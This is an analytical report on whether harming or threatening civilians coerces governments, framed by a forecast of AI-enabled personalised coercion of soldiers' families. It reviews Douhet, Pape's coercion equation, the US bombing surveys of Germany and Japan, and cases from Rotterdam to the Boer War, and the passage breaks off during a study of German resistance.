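# Does targeting civilian morale work, and what does the answer imply for AI-enabled personalised coercion?

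## How hurting civilians is supposed to change a government's mind

Governments at war have often tried to win by making the other side's civilians suffer. They have bombed cities, blockaded ports and cut off trade, hoping that frightened or hungry people will want the war to stop and that their leaders will then stop it. Military planners turned this hope into a doctrine soon after the First World War, and people have argued ever since about whether it works. Some hold that enough suffering breaks a population's will to fight, while others hold that it mostly makes people angry at whoever inflicts it and that the outcome of a war depends on what happens to the armies.

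The argument has come back because artificial intelligence (AI) makes it cheap to threaten people individually, by name, whereas bombing is expensive and hits whole neighbourhoods. Brian Michelson, a retired US colonel, describes the worry in *Data as Ammunition*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. He contrasts the American attacks that killed Admiral Yamamoto in 1943 and General Soleimani in 2020, which took thousands of hours to prepare, with an automated digital attack that takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing. An adversary could therefore target junior soldiers, their families and their friends as readily as generals. Michelson expects that soldiers who knew their families were under attack would be far less willing to serve.

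That is a forecast, and Michelson gives no case of it coming true. But the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has warned of massive amounts of traceable data about military personnel, and *When the homefront becomes the (cyber) front line* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described menacing social-media messages to relatives of American soldiers in Kuwait. AI-enabled personalised coercion is a name for this method, in which AI writes, sends or sustains threats or harassment against a named person, using that person's own data. Whether it could work depends on the older question of how hurting people could change what a government does at all.

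### Coercion, punishment and denial

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make an opponent choose to comply, rather than defeating it by force. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A fighter can knock a man out without his cooperation, but to walk him to jail, the fighter uses a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases while he keeps walking. Similarly, an army can overrun a province by force alone. A state that wants another government to sign an agreement, withdraw or stop fighting needs that government to comply.

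Schelling called the power to hurt a form of bargaining power. Giving in cannot undo violence that has already happened, so only violence still to come can give people a reason to do it. On this account, the best threat is one that nobody has to carry out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet Schelling wrote that violence made the Danes submit.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape divided coercion into punishment and denial. Punishment raises the suffering of the opponent's people until giving in seems better. Denial convinces the opponent that its military plan cannot succeed, so further suffering would achieve nothing. Punishment can also mean killing soldiers in large numbers to exploit a country's dislike of casualties. Under Pape's strict test of success, coercion has failed if the coercer gets what it wants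 only after completely defeating the other side, even though it has won the war.

### Douhet's chain

The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet gave the classic account of punishment in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He imagined a single bombing unit dropping about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on a circle some 250 metres in radius in the centre of a large city. The explosions would be followed by fires, and then gas would keep everyone out of the area. By the next day, life in the city would have stopped. If the same thing happened to ten, twenty or fifty cities, he argued, the news would spread and people in places that had not been bombed would flee to the countryside. Public order and production would collapse, and the people would finally "rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had time to mobilise.

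Douhet had little evidence that bombing would cause panic. His one example was a funeral at Brescia for the victims of an earlier raid, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy plane and set off a panic. He inferred the rest from his belief that civilians are the part of a nation least able to bear bombing. He even thought such wars might prove more humane than earlier ones, because they would end quickly.

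Airmen in other countries also expected bombing to force surrender, but they described different steps leading to it. Hugh Trenchard, the first chief of Britain's Royal Air Force, became famous for claiming that the "moral effect" of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one. Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School preferred to destroy the systems that civilians live on. Pape quotes a 1939 lecture there that used New York as its example: cutting the aqueducts, railway bridges and power stations would force people to leave the city. The school's theory was that a population in that condition would lose the will to fight and the state would surrender.

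Schelling disagreed with Douhet about timing. Douhet wanted to do the greatest damage in the shortest time, but Schelling thought a coercer who destroys everything at once loses their leverage, because the victim has nothing left to protect. Pape points to a deeper disagreement about how victims react. Schelling assumed they calculate what will happen next, while Douhet assumed they break down over what has already happened to them. A threat that suits one kind of victim may be useless against the other.

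Douhet also failed to distinguish how people feel about a war from how well they carry out their part in it. The word "morale" covers both. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry into the effects of the air war, had a morale division assigned to study both the attitudes of bombed Germans and their willingness and capacity to keep supporting the war effort. One can change without the other. Pape notes that German and Japanese civilians kept working after they had stopped believing in victory.

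One of the Survey's diagrams, reproduced in *How to break morale and how to forget a war* on the historian's blog Airminded, shows bombs falling on a building labelled "will to resist". The building's layers run from belief in victory to actual resistance. Propaganda, air-raid protection, relief work and police terror prop it up from outside. These props matter because a government with enough of them can keep people at their posts long after they have lost hope.

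Resolve is the willingness to keep enduring losses instead of conceding. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) lists this as one of several senses of the word. A population and a cabinet can differ in how much resolve they have.

### Pape's equation

Pape wrote the target's decision as a sum:

R = B p(B) − C p(C)

Here R is the value of resisting. B stands for the benefits resistance might secure, usually control of some territory, and p(B) for the chance of securing them by fighting on. C stands for the costs of resistance and p(C) for the chance of suffering them. The target concedes when R falls below zero.

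Pape puts no numbers into the equation, so the ones here are invented to show how it works. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to the target, which has an even chance of keeping it. The threatened harm is 40 and is 90 per cent likely to occur. Then R is 50 minus 36, or 14, and the target resists. The other rows of the table change one or two terms at a time.

| Situation | B | p(B) | C | p(C) | R | Target |
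|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.9 | 14 | resists |
| Punishment: more harm | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | −4 | concedes |
| Denial: worse odds of winning | 100 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.9 | −6 | concedes |
| More harm, which also raises the stakes | 120 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 6 | resists |
| More harm, half likely even after surrender | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 − 0.5 | 26 | resists |

Rearranging the formula shows that the target gives in once the harm, C, exceeds B p(B) / p(C), which is about 56 at the starting point. Punishment tries to push the harm above that threshold. Denial lowers the threshold, to about 33 in the third row, so a harm of 40 that was bearable before becomes too much. This is Pape's main theoretical claim, that people will accept a great deal of harm for something they expect to get but very little for something they have given up on.

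Pape argues that a coercer can seldom lower the stakes, B, because attachment to a homeland comes from language, culture and history, which no outsider can alter during a dispute. But harming civilians can easily raise B by accident, as in the fourth row. War propaganda portrays the enemy as monstrous, talk of negotiation starts to look like treason, and people who have already lost a great deal hate to see it wasted. An outside attack can also produce a rally effect, a rise in support for the government or for resistance. In the example, B has only to pass 108 to cancel the extra harm, so an 8 per cent rise in the stakes undoes a 50 per cent rise in suffering. The margin is this thin because of the numbers chosen, but with other numbers the same attack could still increase both the suffering and the stakes.

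The equation is better for sorting arguments than for predicting outcomes. It treats a state as one person with one set of values. Pape says he set aside domestic politics and psychology to isolate the military side of coercion, but politics and psychology are central to any question about morale. Barry Watts, one of the critics discussed in a War on the Rocks retrospective on the book, complained that Pape's picture of war was too linear and left too little room for chance, uncertainty and friction.

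### Why surrender has to end the harm

The last row of the table covers the harm that surrender itself can bring, up to and including genocide. Pape discusses this harm in the text, but the equation has no separate term for it. People who expect the worst from surrender will fight on even when they are losing.

Suppose that a target which concedes still has a 0.5 chance of suffering the same harm. Resisting then adds only 0.4 to its risk, so the harm that counts against resistance is 60 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 24, and R is 26. The target is now more inclined to resist than it was before the coercer raised the harm from 40 to 60. To get a concession, the coercer would have to raise C above 125, more than double what was enough when conceding guaranteed safety. With C at 60, even a 7 per cent chance of suffering the harm after conceding is enough to keep the target resisting.

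The coercer here lacks assurance, a believable promise that compliance will end the harm. Schelling saw the need for it in 1966, because the victim has a choice to make only if the pain depends on the victim's behaviour. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, has since built a theory on this point. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) illustrates it with the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and who therefore says whatever he likes.

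Pauly thinks that neglect of assurance, the promise that conceding will bring relief, helps to explain why American threats so often fail. Different counts put their success rate at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, which is poor for the strongest country in the world. Targets have good reasons to doubt that promise. The coercer may make further demands, a second coercer may carry on regardless, or the concession may reveal something that invites another threat. Steps that make a threat more frightening also tend to make the promise of restraint less believable, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Cebul and colleagues likewise hold that coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance, and they link the credibility of the assurance to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A primer from the US Air Force's Air University adds that making compliance more attractive serves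 the same purpose as making resistance less attractive.

This complicates threats against named people. In theory, the target of a selective threat, one tied to what a particular person does, can avoid harm by complying. But a family that receives a menacing message from a stranger may not know who sent it, what would satisfy the sender, or whether the sender could call off anyone else.

### From suffering to policy

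Civilian suffering can change policy most directly through a government's concern for its people. Even if morale holds, the government may give in when too many of them die. This is the plain reading of Pape's C. The other routes depend on changes in the people themselves.

Douhet's theory relied on civilians revolting. Pape doubts this mechanism because hardship frustrates people but seldom turns them against a government unless they have come to doubt the worth of the whole political system. Even then, a small body of loyal troops can usually disperse them. Pressure can also come from elites, such as ministers, generals and industrialists, who can tell a leader that the war is no longer worth it or replace the leader. This requires less of the public, though wartime suspicion of doves hinders it too.

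Attacks on civilians may also reduce war production. People who have lost their homes or spent the night in a shelter may turn up late for work or not at all, so factories make fewer shells. Finally, soldiers may fight worse or desert, and other people may decline to enlist, because of what is happening to them or at home. General Sherman had a similar idea as he marched through Georgia in the American Civil War. If Southerners wanted peace, he wrote, "they and their relatives must stop the war".

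These routes affect Pape's equation in different ways. Revolt and elite pressure change who decides, or how much the deciders care about the harm. Lost work and desertion lower p(B), the chance of winning, as denial does. So a campaign of harassment against soldiers' families may look like punishment, but if it worked by causing desertion, it would work as denial. It would leave the high command short of soldiers, whether or not commanders cared about the families' suffering.

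Schelling saw the same split in London in 1940. Churchill feared that the bombing might make Londoners panic. To Londoners the bombs were pure violence, but to the government they were a source of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A few casualties were not going to coerce Churchill. Similarly, fire that makes soldiers run coerces the soldiers but only frustrates their commanders.

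Douhet's theory therefore depends on two separate claims, that harm changes what people feel or do and that these changes affect the government's decisions. Polling evidence that a bombed town is gloomier than its neighbours bears only on the first claim. A surrender after a bombing campaign doesn't establish either claim unless there is evidence that civilian suffering, rather than the state of the army, led the decision-makers to surrender.

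## The case that punishing civilians fails

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, the British government's chief scientific adviser, sent Winston Churchill a short calculation. He estimated that each new bomber would fly about 14 missions with roughly three tons of bombs, dropping about 40 tons in all. German raids on Birmingham and Hull suggested that one ton falling on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless, so each bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and some 22 million Germans lived in 58 large towns. If half the bombs landed on those towns, most of their inhabitants would lose their homes.

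The sum is right on its own assumptions, since 200,000 tons of bombs would make between 20 and 40 million people homeless. Cherwell then argued that losing a home seemed to upset people more than the death of friends or even relatives. He wrote that people in Hull had shown signs of strain after losing one house in ten, and that the bombers could do ten times as much harm to each German town. He had little doubt that this would "break the spirit of the people". The memorandum, which historians call the dehousing paper, reached Churchill while other services were competing with the air force for resources, and it helped the air force to keep its bombing campaign.

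Cherwell's critics attacked his arithmetic. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, expected 7,000 bombers and thought that no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. With those figures, Cherwell's calculation gives 7 to 14 million homeless. Patrick Blackett, who directed operational research for the navy, thought the paper overstated what the bombers could do by 600 per cent. But the claim about morale had the least evidence behind it. The scientists studying Hull and Birmingham, who had supplied Cherwell's figures, published their conclusions nine days after his paper. They had found anxiety, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either town.

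### What bombing did to Germans

Three years later, American researchers could test the prediction by questioning German civilians. In June and July 1945 they interviewed 3,711 people in 34 towns in the western zones of Germany, and the results fill much of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). The towns ranged from places that had never been bombed to cities hit with almost 50,000 tons of bombs. One group answered direct questions about air raids. Another talked about the war in general, and the interviewers raised bombing only near the end to avoid leading people to blame it for everything. The researchers also read captured letters and the secret reports on public mood that local agents had written for Nazi officials.

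Bombing made people miserable. In the interviews, 91 per cent named it as the hardest thing civilians had to bear, and even in the unbombed towns 88 per cent did. More than a third of those who had been through a big raid suffered lasting fear. By the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, though they gave military defeats as the reason far more often than air raids.

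The Survey also looked for signs that bombing had hardened the population and found almost none. In 500 interviews that its analysts read closely, they found no case of bombing permanently raising someone's morale, and a temporary rise in only 2 per cent. About a third of Germans blamed the Allies for the raids. Much of the anger went to the Nazi leaders, who had started the air war and could not stop the bombers. So bombing can fail without a rally effect, even when people are sick of the war and furious with their own government.

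Cherwell had assumed that more destruction would do proportionately more harm to morale. The table compares towns by the average weight of bombs dropped on them, using the interviews in which bombing came up last. All rows except the final one are percentages.

| | No bombs | About 500 tons | About 6,000 tons | About 30,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High morale on the Survey's index | 56 | 51 | 42 | 44 |
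| Willing to accept unconditional surrender | 51 | 54 | 59 | 59 |
| Thought leaders wanted the best for the people | 62 | 52 | 44 | 48 |
| Listened illegally to Allied radio | 27 | 38 | 35 | 36 |
| Average days off work in 1944 | 17 | 22 | 21 | 24 |

The first 6,000 tons of bombs did nearly all the damage to morale. Raising the total to 30,000 tons hardly changed any survey answer, and trust in the leaders was slightly higher in the most heavily bombed cities than in the moderately bombed ones.

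Bombs destroyed about 1.9 million German homes, roughly one in ten, whereas Cherwell's plan implied at least 4 million. A defender of Cherwell could therefore argue that his plan was never fully carried out. The closest test of his idea is the cities that lost 60 to 80 per cent of their homes. Morale fell as destruction rose to between 20 and 39 per cent of homes, but beyond that it changed little, and in no consistent direction.

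The Survey offered two explanations for this levelling off. People with the worst morale tended to leave the most heavily bombed cities, so the interviewers missed them. Very heavy raids also made people apathetic, and they stopped criticising the government because they had stopped thinking about politics. The Survey concluded that the same tonnage would have hurt morale more if the Allies had scattered it in light raids over as many towns as possible. It thought that, with better research and propaganda to match, the effect might have been "perhaps even crucial".

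That is a guess about a campaign that never took place. The table gives it limited support, because 500 tons raised willingness to surrender by only three points. The true effect was probably larger, since bombing also affected the unbombed towns. They had constant alarms, took in evacuees with terrible stories, and expected to be bombed themselves. Comparing them with bombed towns therefore understates what bombing did to the country as a whole, and nobody can say by how much.

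Personal loss mattered more than the tonnage of bombs dropped. Morale was high among 59 per cent of people whom the raids had not directly harmed and 35 per cent of those who had been injured or had a casualty in their immediate family, and this effect did not level off. Willingness to surrender was 49 per cent in the first group and 61 per cent in the second. That is a real difference, but about half of the unharmed were willing to surrender, and more than a third of the worst affected were not.

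German morale differed much more by political belief than by exposure to bombing. In the heavily bombed cities, 20 per cent of committed Nazis were willing to surrender, compared with 65 per cent of non-Nazis. As a group, Nazis under heavy bombing had better morale than non-Nazis who had never experienced a raid. People terrified by the raids were no more willing to surrender than people who stayed calm. Douhet's theory depended on terror leading civilians to demand peace, but in Germany the two were largely unrelated.

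### Why people kept working

Bombing reduced German workers' output less than it lowered their morale. According to German government statistics, air attacks directly caused the loss of about 4 per cent of working hours in 1944. Sickness, leave, lateness and other causes accounted for another 11 per cent, a share that hardly varied with the weight of bombing. The Survey estimated that in the last six to eight months of the war, extra absence took away at least 15 per cent of working hours, and those who did turn up produced at least 10 per cent less per hour. Bombing caused a good part of these losses, although the whole country was collapsing by then. The Survey judged that low morale did reduce production, but that the effect was not crucial to the German war effort.

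One interview illustrates how despair and obedience went together. A 25-year-old woman from Duisburg described sheltering in a cellar with her newborn son during the great raid of October 1944. People around her were crying and praying, and saying they had the Führer to thank for this. When she got home there was no running water. The Nazi welfare organisation gave the family soap, and then food for eight days. The interviewer asked whether the raids had ever made her want to stop. She replied that people had no choice but to carry on, though she had often been tired of it all.

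Fear of the police explains part of that answer. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and an estimated 26,000 to 28,000 Germans for refusing to work. The Survey also gave weight to habits of obedience and hard work, and to a nationalism that had taught people to expect disaster if Germany lost.

Bombing itself was another reason Germans did not revolt. An informant in Hanover told the researchers that the raids had made underground work against the regime harder because people were too busy keeping their families alive to prepare a revolution. According to a report from Freiburg, the major attack of November 1944 had taken the fighting spirit out of the city. Most of the active opposition groups in heavily bombed cities had opposed the Nazis before the bombing. Some later statistical studies, of German pilots and of resistance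 to the regime, find clearer effects of bombing than the interviewers did, but the regime still lasted until Allied armies overran it.

### Japan

The American researchers repeated the study in Japan in November and December 1945, with about 3,150 interviews. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947) reports the findings. Interviewers of Japanese ancestry asked people aged 16 to 70 a standard set of questions, again leaving bombing until late in the conversation. The sample excluded former servicemen and some outlying regions but represented about 86 per cent of the country's civilians.

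Japanese civilians had been through a much shorter campaign than the Germans, but a very destructive one. Bombers had destroyed an average of 43 per cent of each of Japan's 68 largest cities, and more than 8.5 million people had left them. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) put civilian casualties over nine months, including those from the two atomic bombs, at about 806,000, of whom 330,000 died. By its count, 64 per cent of the population had come to feel personally unable to go on with the war before the surrender.

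This is the highest figure available to anyone arguing for punishment. People most often gave air attack as the reason, and shortages of food and other goods were also a major factor. Some 28 per cent never reached that point. One young housewife said she had been prepared to give up her children and fight to the death. Even among those who still thought Japan could win decisively, 43 per cent had had enough. As in Germany, whether a person's own town had been hit made only a small difference.

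The Japanese did not revolt, though. About three in five workers admitted to missing at least a day's work in 1945, and about two in five had missed more than two weeks. People with the very highest morale stayed away least, but otherwise absence had no visible connection with morale. The Survey concluded that bombing had mainly damaged people's capacity to work. People missed work because they were ill, were looking for food, or no longer had a factory to go to. Those who had despaired could still go to work, or the authorities could force them to.

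Fear of what defeat would bring also kept people from giving up. During the war, 68 per cent had expected brutality, starvation, enslavement or annihilation if Japan lost, and only 4 per cent had expected good treatment. One munitions worker had learned at school that the Americans would torture her. Every raid gave people like her another reason to want the war over, but also another reason to believe what they had heard about the enemy, so without assurance about how they would be treated, even exhausted people can see no way out.

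The Survey did give morale a part in the surrender. Japan's ruling group had split, and the faction that wanted peace could point to popular discontent as a threat to all of them. It also counted on public exhaustion to stop army die-hards from winning support for a coup. But the Survey also states that low morale was not the great factor behind the surrender, and it describes a country starved of materials by the blockade and smashed by bombardment. Pape goes further, arguing that Japan's leaders gave in once they stopped believing that the army could defeat an invasion, which would make the surrender a case of denial. On either reading, low morale did not itself compel the government to stop, even though nearly two-thirds of the population felt unable to go on.

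In both sets of interviews, people in a defeated country were telling representatives of the victorious army, months afterwards, how they had felt, so they had reasons to exaggerate their weariness and play down their loyalty. That bias would make bombing look more effective at lowering morale than it was, so it does not undermine the finding that low morale changed so little. It does weaken the claim that Germans and Japanese mostly blamed their own leaders. The Survey noted that 40 per cent of the Japanese still spoke of wartime hatred, anger or contempt for Americans, although they had good reason to be polite.

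### Pape's explanation

Two defeated dictatorships are limited evidence for a general rule. Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and studied five of the target countries closely: Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Besides punishment and denial, he distinguished risk, which means raising the damage step by step so that the opponent can give in before the worst arrives, and decapitation, which means striking leaders and their communications. He concluded that only denial works. Governments conceded when they could no longer hold the disputed territory by force, and civilian suffering made little difference to when they did.

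Part of his explanation is that countries under bombing are usually fighting over land they regard as their own, so B in his equation is large and the harm needed to outweigh it is enormous. Conventional bombs seldom do that much harm. People had generally expected bombing to kill or injure several million Germans. The Survey estimated about a million casualties, including 305,000 deaths, or half of one per cent of the population.

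Governments and people also adapt. Air attack moved nearly 4.9 million Germans out of their homes, most of them after June 1943. The evacuation was chaotic and unpopular, but the Survey still thought morale would have suffered more without it. Shelters, rationing and dispersal also reduce the harm from bombing, so each additional ton hurts less. A modern state can also police whatever discontent is left.

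Pape's remaining reason is nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer for their country and, he argues, turns their anger on the attacker. If people in Hamburg and Tokyo did blame their own leaders more than the bombers, as the interviews suggest, nationalism cannot have worked quite as he describes. It may have mattered more as a fear of defeat. This matters little to an air force, since angry people in a police state went to work whoever they blamed. It matters more for predicting what would happen in a country with a free press and elections, where people can act on their anger at the government.

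### Fifty-three attempts

Pape chose and classified his own cases. In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) statistically tested every attempt they could identify between 1917 and 1999 to coerce a government with air power. They used a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of success while holding the others constant. According to *How Effective Is Air Power?*, a blog post on The Dish, 19 of the 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 per cent.

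Coercion attempts were more successful when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians had no effect. Attempts were less successful when the attacker demanded a change of leader, unsurprisingly, since the leader deciding whether to give in would lose power and perhaps his life.

Horowitz and Reiter also found that whether the target was a democracy made no difference. If the secret police had been the main reason German and Japanese civilians did not give in, democracies should have given in more easily. The finding covers every kind of air coercion, so it cannot settle that question alone, but British experience in 1941 points the same way. In eleven British war plants during one period of the Blitz, absence from all causes averaged 7.4 per cent of working time, about half the rate that Germany reached in 1944.

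With only 53 cases, a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points in success rates could easily go unnoticed. If the cases were split into two equal groups, one with highly exposed civilians and one without, the success rates would have to differ by about 26 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. "No effect" therefore means that any effect was too small or too irregular to show up in these cases. But the same cases were enough to reveal the effect of military vulnerability, so if attacking civilians worked as well as attacking armies, that should have shown up too.

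The results also depend on how researchers judge a population's vulnerability, what the attacker really demanded, and whether a partial concession counts as success. Pape's strict test counts Germany in 1945 as a failure because the Allies had to conquer it, and a different test would give a different total. Horowitz and Reiter counted a threat as successful if the target complied without being attacked or yielded shortly after an attack began. Even with this looser definition, they found that civilian vulnerability did not matter. That is reassuring, although both studies necessarily draw on many of the same wars.

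### Threats that worked before anyone bombed

A harder problem is that Pape's study covers only bombing campaigns, so it leaves out governments that gave in without being bombed. One of these is Denmark, Schelling's example of a country that submitted to violence. The governments that do get bombed are disproportionately stubborn.

This could distort the overall success rate. It might even reverse the comparison between punishment and denial, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

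| | Threats made | Gave in at once | Bombed | Gave in under bombing | Success among the bombed | Success among all threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to civilians | 50 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 68% |
| Threat to the army | 50 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 52% |

In this example, threats to civilians work better, because most never have to be carried out. But anyone who saw only the bombing campaigns would conclude that attacking armies works twice as well as attacking civilians.

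According to The Dish's summary of their definitions, Horowitz and Reiter included explicit threats that succeeded without an attack, which answers part of this objection. They could not include threats that stayed secret, or governments that gave way before anyone made an explicit demand. The reversal would happen in reality only if governments were much more afraid for their civilians before a war than during it. That could be true, since a government deciding before the raids on Germany began would have been weighing the several million casualties people expected, not the million or so that followed.

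Because of the selection problem, the evidence covers only governments that ignored the threat of bombing and were then bombed. Bombing civilians still has a poor record against those governments. But we cannot tell from this record how often the threat of civilian suffering was enough to change a government's mind, so these studies do not justify dismissing threats in general.

### The airpower historians' objection

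Venable and Lukasik (2021), military historians who teach at the US Air Force's staff college, raise a different objection in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*. They argue that Pape misdescribed the air force he was criticising. They write that American airmen have rarely advocated punishing civilians except against Japan and Korea, and that most of what Pape's readers think of as punishment was aimed at something else. In the last weeks of the Vietnam War, bombers over Hanoi mostly hit military targets, and the suffering of civilians was a side effect. In the Gulf War, planners attacked Iraq's electricity chiefly to disable air defences and communications, though they also welcomed the effect on the public.

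This criticism of the categories is fair. When one power station serves both a radar network and a maternity ward, whether an attack on it counts as "denial" or "punishment" depends on which purpose the classifier thinks mattered more. Venable and Lukasik also cite Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman, who think Pape gave bombing too little credit for strengthening other kinds of pressure. They cite John Warden, a retired air force colonel, who objected that many wars are about more than territory. If Warden is right, B may sometimes be small, and modest harm could be enough.

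Even Venable and Lukasik write that Pape is most likely correct that punishment does not work, especially against totalitarian states. They defend instead the bombing of industry and transport in support of armies. Their best evidence comes from historians of the Second World War such as Adam Tooze, who found that attacks on the German economy and transport system after September 1944 had devastating effects on the war machine. These attacks were a form of denial, carried out far from the front. They crippled the German army, whereas the destruction of houses under Cherwell's plan had failed to break civilian morale.

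Venable and Lukasik's strongest evidence comes from Serbia in 1999, three years after Pape's book. NATO first attacked Slobodan Milosevic's forces in Kosovo, which did little to stop the expulsion of Kosovar Albanians. He moved towards a settlement only after NATO began hitting targets deep inside Serbia. Serbs believed that NATO was hitting civilians deliberately, and Venable and Lukasik think this belief helped to convince him that it was ready to destroy the country's infrastructure. They add that he also faced diplomatic and economic pressure, so nobody can say how much the bombing achieved alone. But the government gave in even though denial had achieved little against its army.

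## The case that it sometimes works

Like Serbia, the Netherlands gave in to bombing while much of its army could still fight. On 14 May 1940, the fifth day of the German invasion, some 54 German aircraft dropped about 97 tons of bombs on the centre of Rotterdam. The bombs and resulting fires killed around 850 people and left about 80,000 homeless. The Germans then threatened to do the same to Utrecht. That evening General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, announced by radio that he was ordering his troops to stop fighting to spare civilians, and he signed the surrender the next morning. Amsterdam, which he also had no means of protecting, escaped similar destruction.

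The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 is among the closest to what Douhet predicted, but the Dutch did not rise up, and their morale had no time to collapse. Their commander surrendered because he expected the bombers to attack Utrecht next. Rotterdam mattered to him mainly as proof that the threat to Utrecht was real, which is how Schelling thought violence should work.

Winkelman was also losing. German tanks had crossed the bridges at Moerdijk and reached the river in Rotterdam, the French troops sent to help had fallen back, and the Dutch had hardly any aircraft left. In Pape's equation, p(B) was close to zero, so a modest amount of further harm was enough. Conceding also meant giving up less than usual, because Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers had left for London the day before and the Dutch state could carry on the war from abroad with its navy and colonies. And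 the Dutch could expect the bombing to stop, since the Germans had no reason to bomb cities their own troops occupied.

The threat therefore probably made the Dutch surrender a few days earlier than they would have anyway. Those days mattered to the Germans, who wanted their tanks in Belgium and France. But the Germans bombed Rotterdam while its garrison commander was still negotiating under an ultimatum, so they punished the city before it could comply.

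### Two centuries of wars

One surrender does not show how often such threats succeed. *Targeting Civilians in War*, by the political scientist Alexander Downes, examines why states attack civilians. Downes compiled a list of every war between states from 1816 to 2003, according to a review for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. His term "civilian victimization" covers both deliberate attacks and methods that kill many civilians without distinguishing them from soldiers, so it can include sieges and blockades as well as bombing raids. About a third of the states in interstate wars targeted civilians, compared with three-quarters of those in colonial wars, according to *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 cases of colonial warfare.

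Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran found in their 2010 chapter *Targeting Civilians to Win?* that states which victimised civilians were more likely to win their wars. Horowitz and Reiter had found that the vulnerability of civilians made no difference, but they counted concessions, whereas Downes and Cochran counted victories, which include outright conquest.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because states do not choose at random whether to attack civilians. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes gave two reasons why they do it. Some states are desperate to win a long war of attrition and save their own soldiers' lives. Others want to annex land and see the people living on it as an obstacle. Desperate states start from a bad position, so they may lose more often even if attacking civilians helps them. Annexing states often have their army on the land already, so they may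 win more often even if attacking civilians adds nothing, and driving people off land isn't coercion in any case.

Two older wars in this literature show how hard it is to separate the effects of civilian suffering from those of the fighting. In September 1870 Prussia and its German allies surrounded Paris. In January 1871 they began shelling the city itself, which killed about a hundred people and did little to weaken the resolve of the rest. Hunger had more effect, and by late January the city had food for only a few more days. The French government, which had also just lost the provincial armies that were supposed to relieve the siege, signed an armistice.

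The siege of Paris coerced the government into a peace that the loudest part of its public opposed. On 22 January, less than a week before the armistice, armed Parisians attacked the town hall because they suspected the government of planning to surrender, and soldiers fired on them. Two months later the city rose in the Commune, partly out of anger at the peace. This is the reverse of Douhet's chain, in which civilians demand peace and the government gives in.

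The South African War of 1899 to 1902 is a stronger case. By late 1900 Britain had occupied both Boer republics, but mounted Boer fighters kept up a guerrilla war. British troops burned about 30,000 farmhouses and moved more than 100,000 Boer civilians, mostly women and children, into concentration camps. About 28,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the Boer population, died of disease, and most of the dead were children. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. In May 1902 delegates from the fighting units met at Vereeniging and voted by 54 to 6 to accept British terms. In their resolution, they listed the deaths of their families in the camps among their reasons.

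This was close to what the report calls proxy punishment, harming relatives in order to control someone else, and it plainly weighed on the men who voted. The same resolution also gave reasons that fit denial, namely that the burned countryside could no longer feed the fighters and that they saw no reasonable prospect of winning. Some Boer commanders were relieved that their families were being fed in the camps, which the British had not intended. At the end of 1901 the British largely stopped bringing new families in, which left the fighters to look after them.

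The Boer fighters held out for well over a year after the camps began to fill. When they surrendered, Britain offered them money for rebuilding and promised eventual self-government, which gave them some assurance about what would follow. The camps may have shortened the war, but it took the deaths of a tenth of the small Boer population, on top of military occupation and hunger.

### Treason in bombed towns

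These cases depend on what governments and commanders decided. The newest revisionist evidence concerns the earlier step in Douhet's argument, whether harm changes what ordinary people do. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, looked for such a change in wartime Germany, where the Strategic Bombing Survey had found despair but very little revolt.

The researchers measured resistance using the records of the People's Court, which had hand-picked Nazi judges and sole jurisdiction over treason in 1943 and 1944. The data cover almost 2,000 defendants. Some had joined the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, and others had hidden fugitives or printed leaflets. A Hamburg schoolteacher who had told pupils that he didn't believe the news was sentenced to four years and died in prison. The researchers used the trial papers to find the month each person's activity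 began, and compared this with the tonnage of bombs dropped on 936 towns.

Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed towns would mislead, because the Allies did not pick towns at random. A big industrial city might attract bombers for its factories and also have many workers who had always opposed the Nazis. So the researchers used two natural experiments, chance events that sent more bombs to some towns than others for reasons unconnected with their politics.

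The B-17, the main American heavy bomber, could reach targets up to about 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England. The Allies bombed 53 per cent of the towns within that range and 9 per cent of those beyond it. Towns just inside and just outside the limit should otherwise have been much alike. Among the 357 towns within 168 kilometres of the limit, those inside it had 1.9 per cent more new resistance cases a month. Adena and colleagues calculate from this that doubling the tonnage raised resistance by about 12 per cent.

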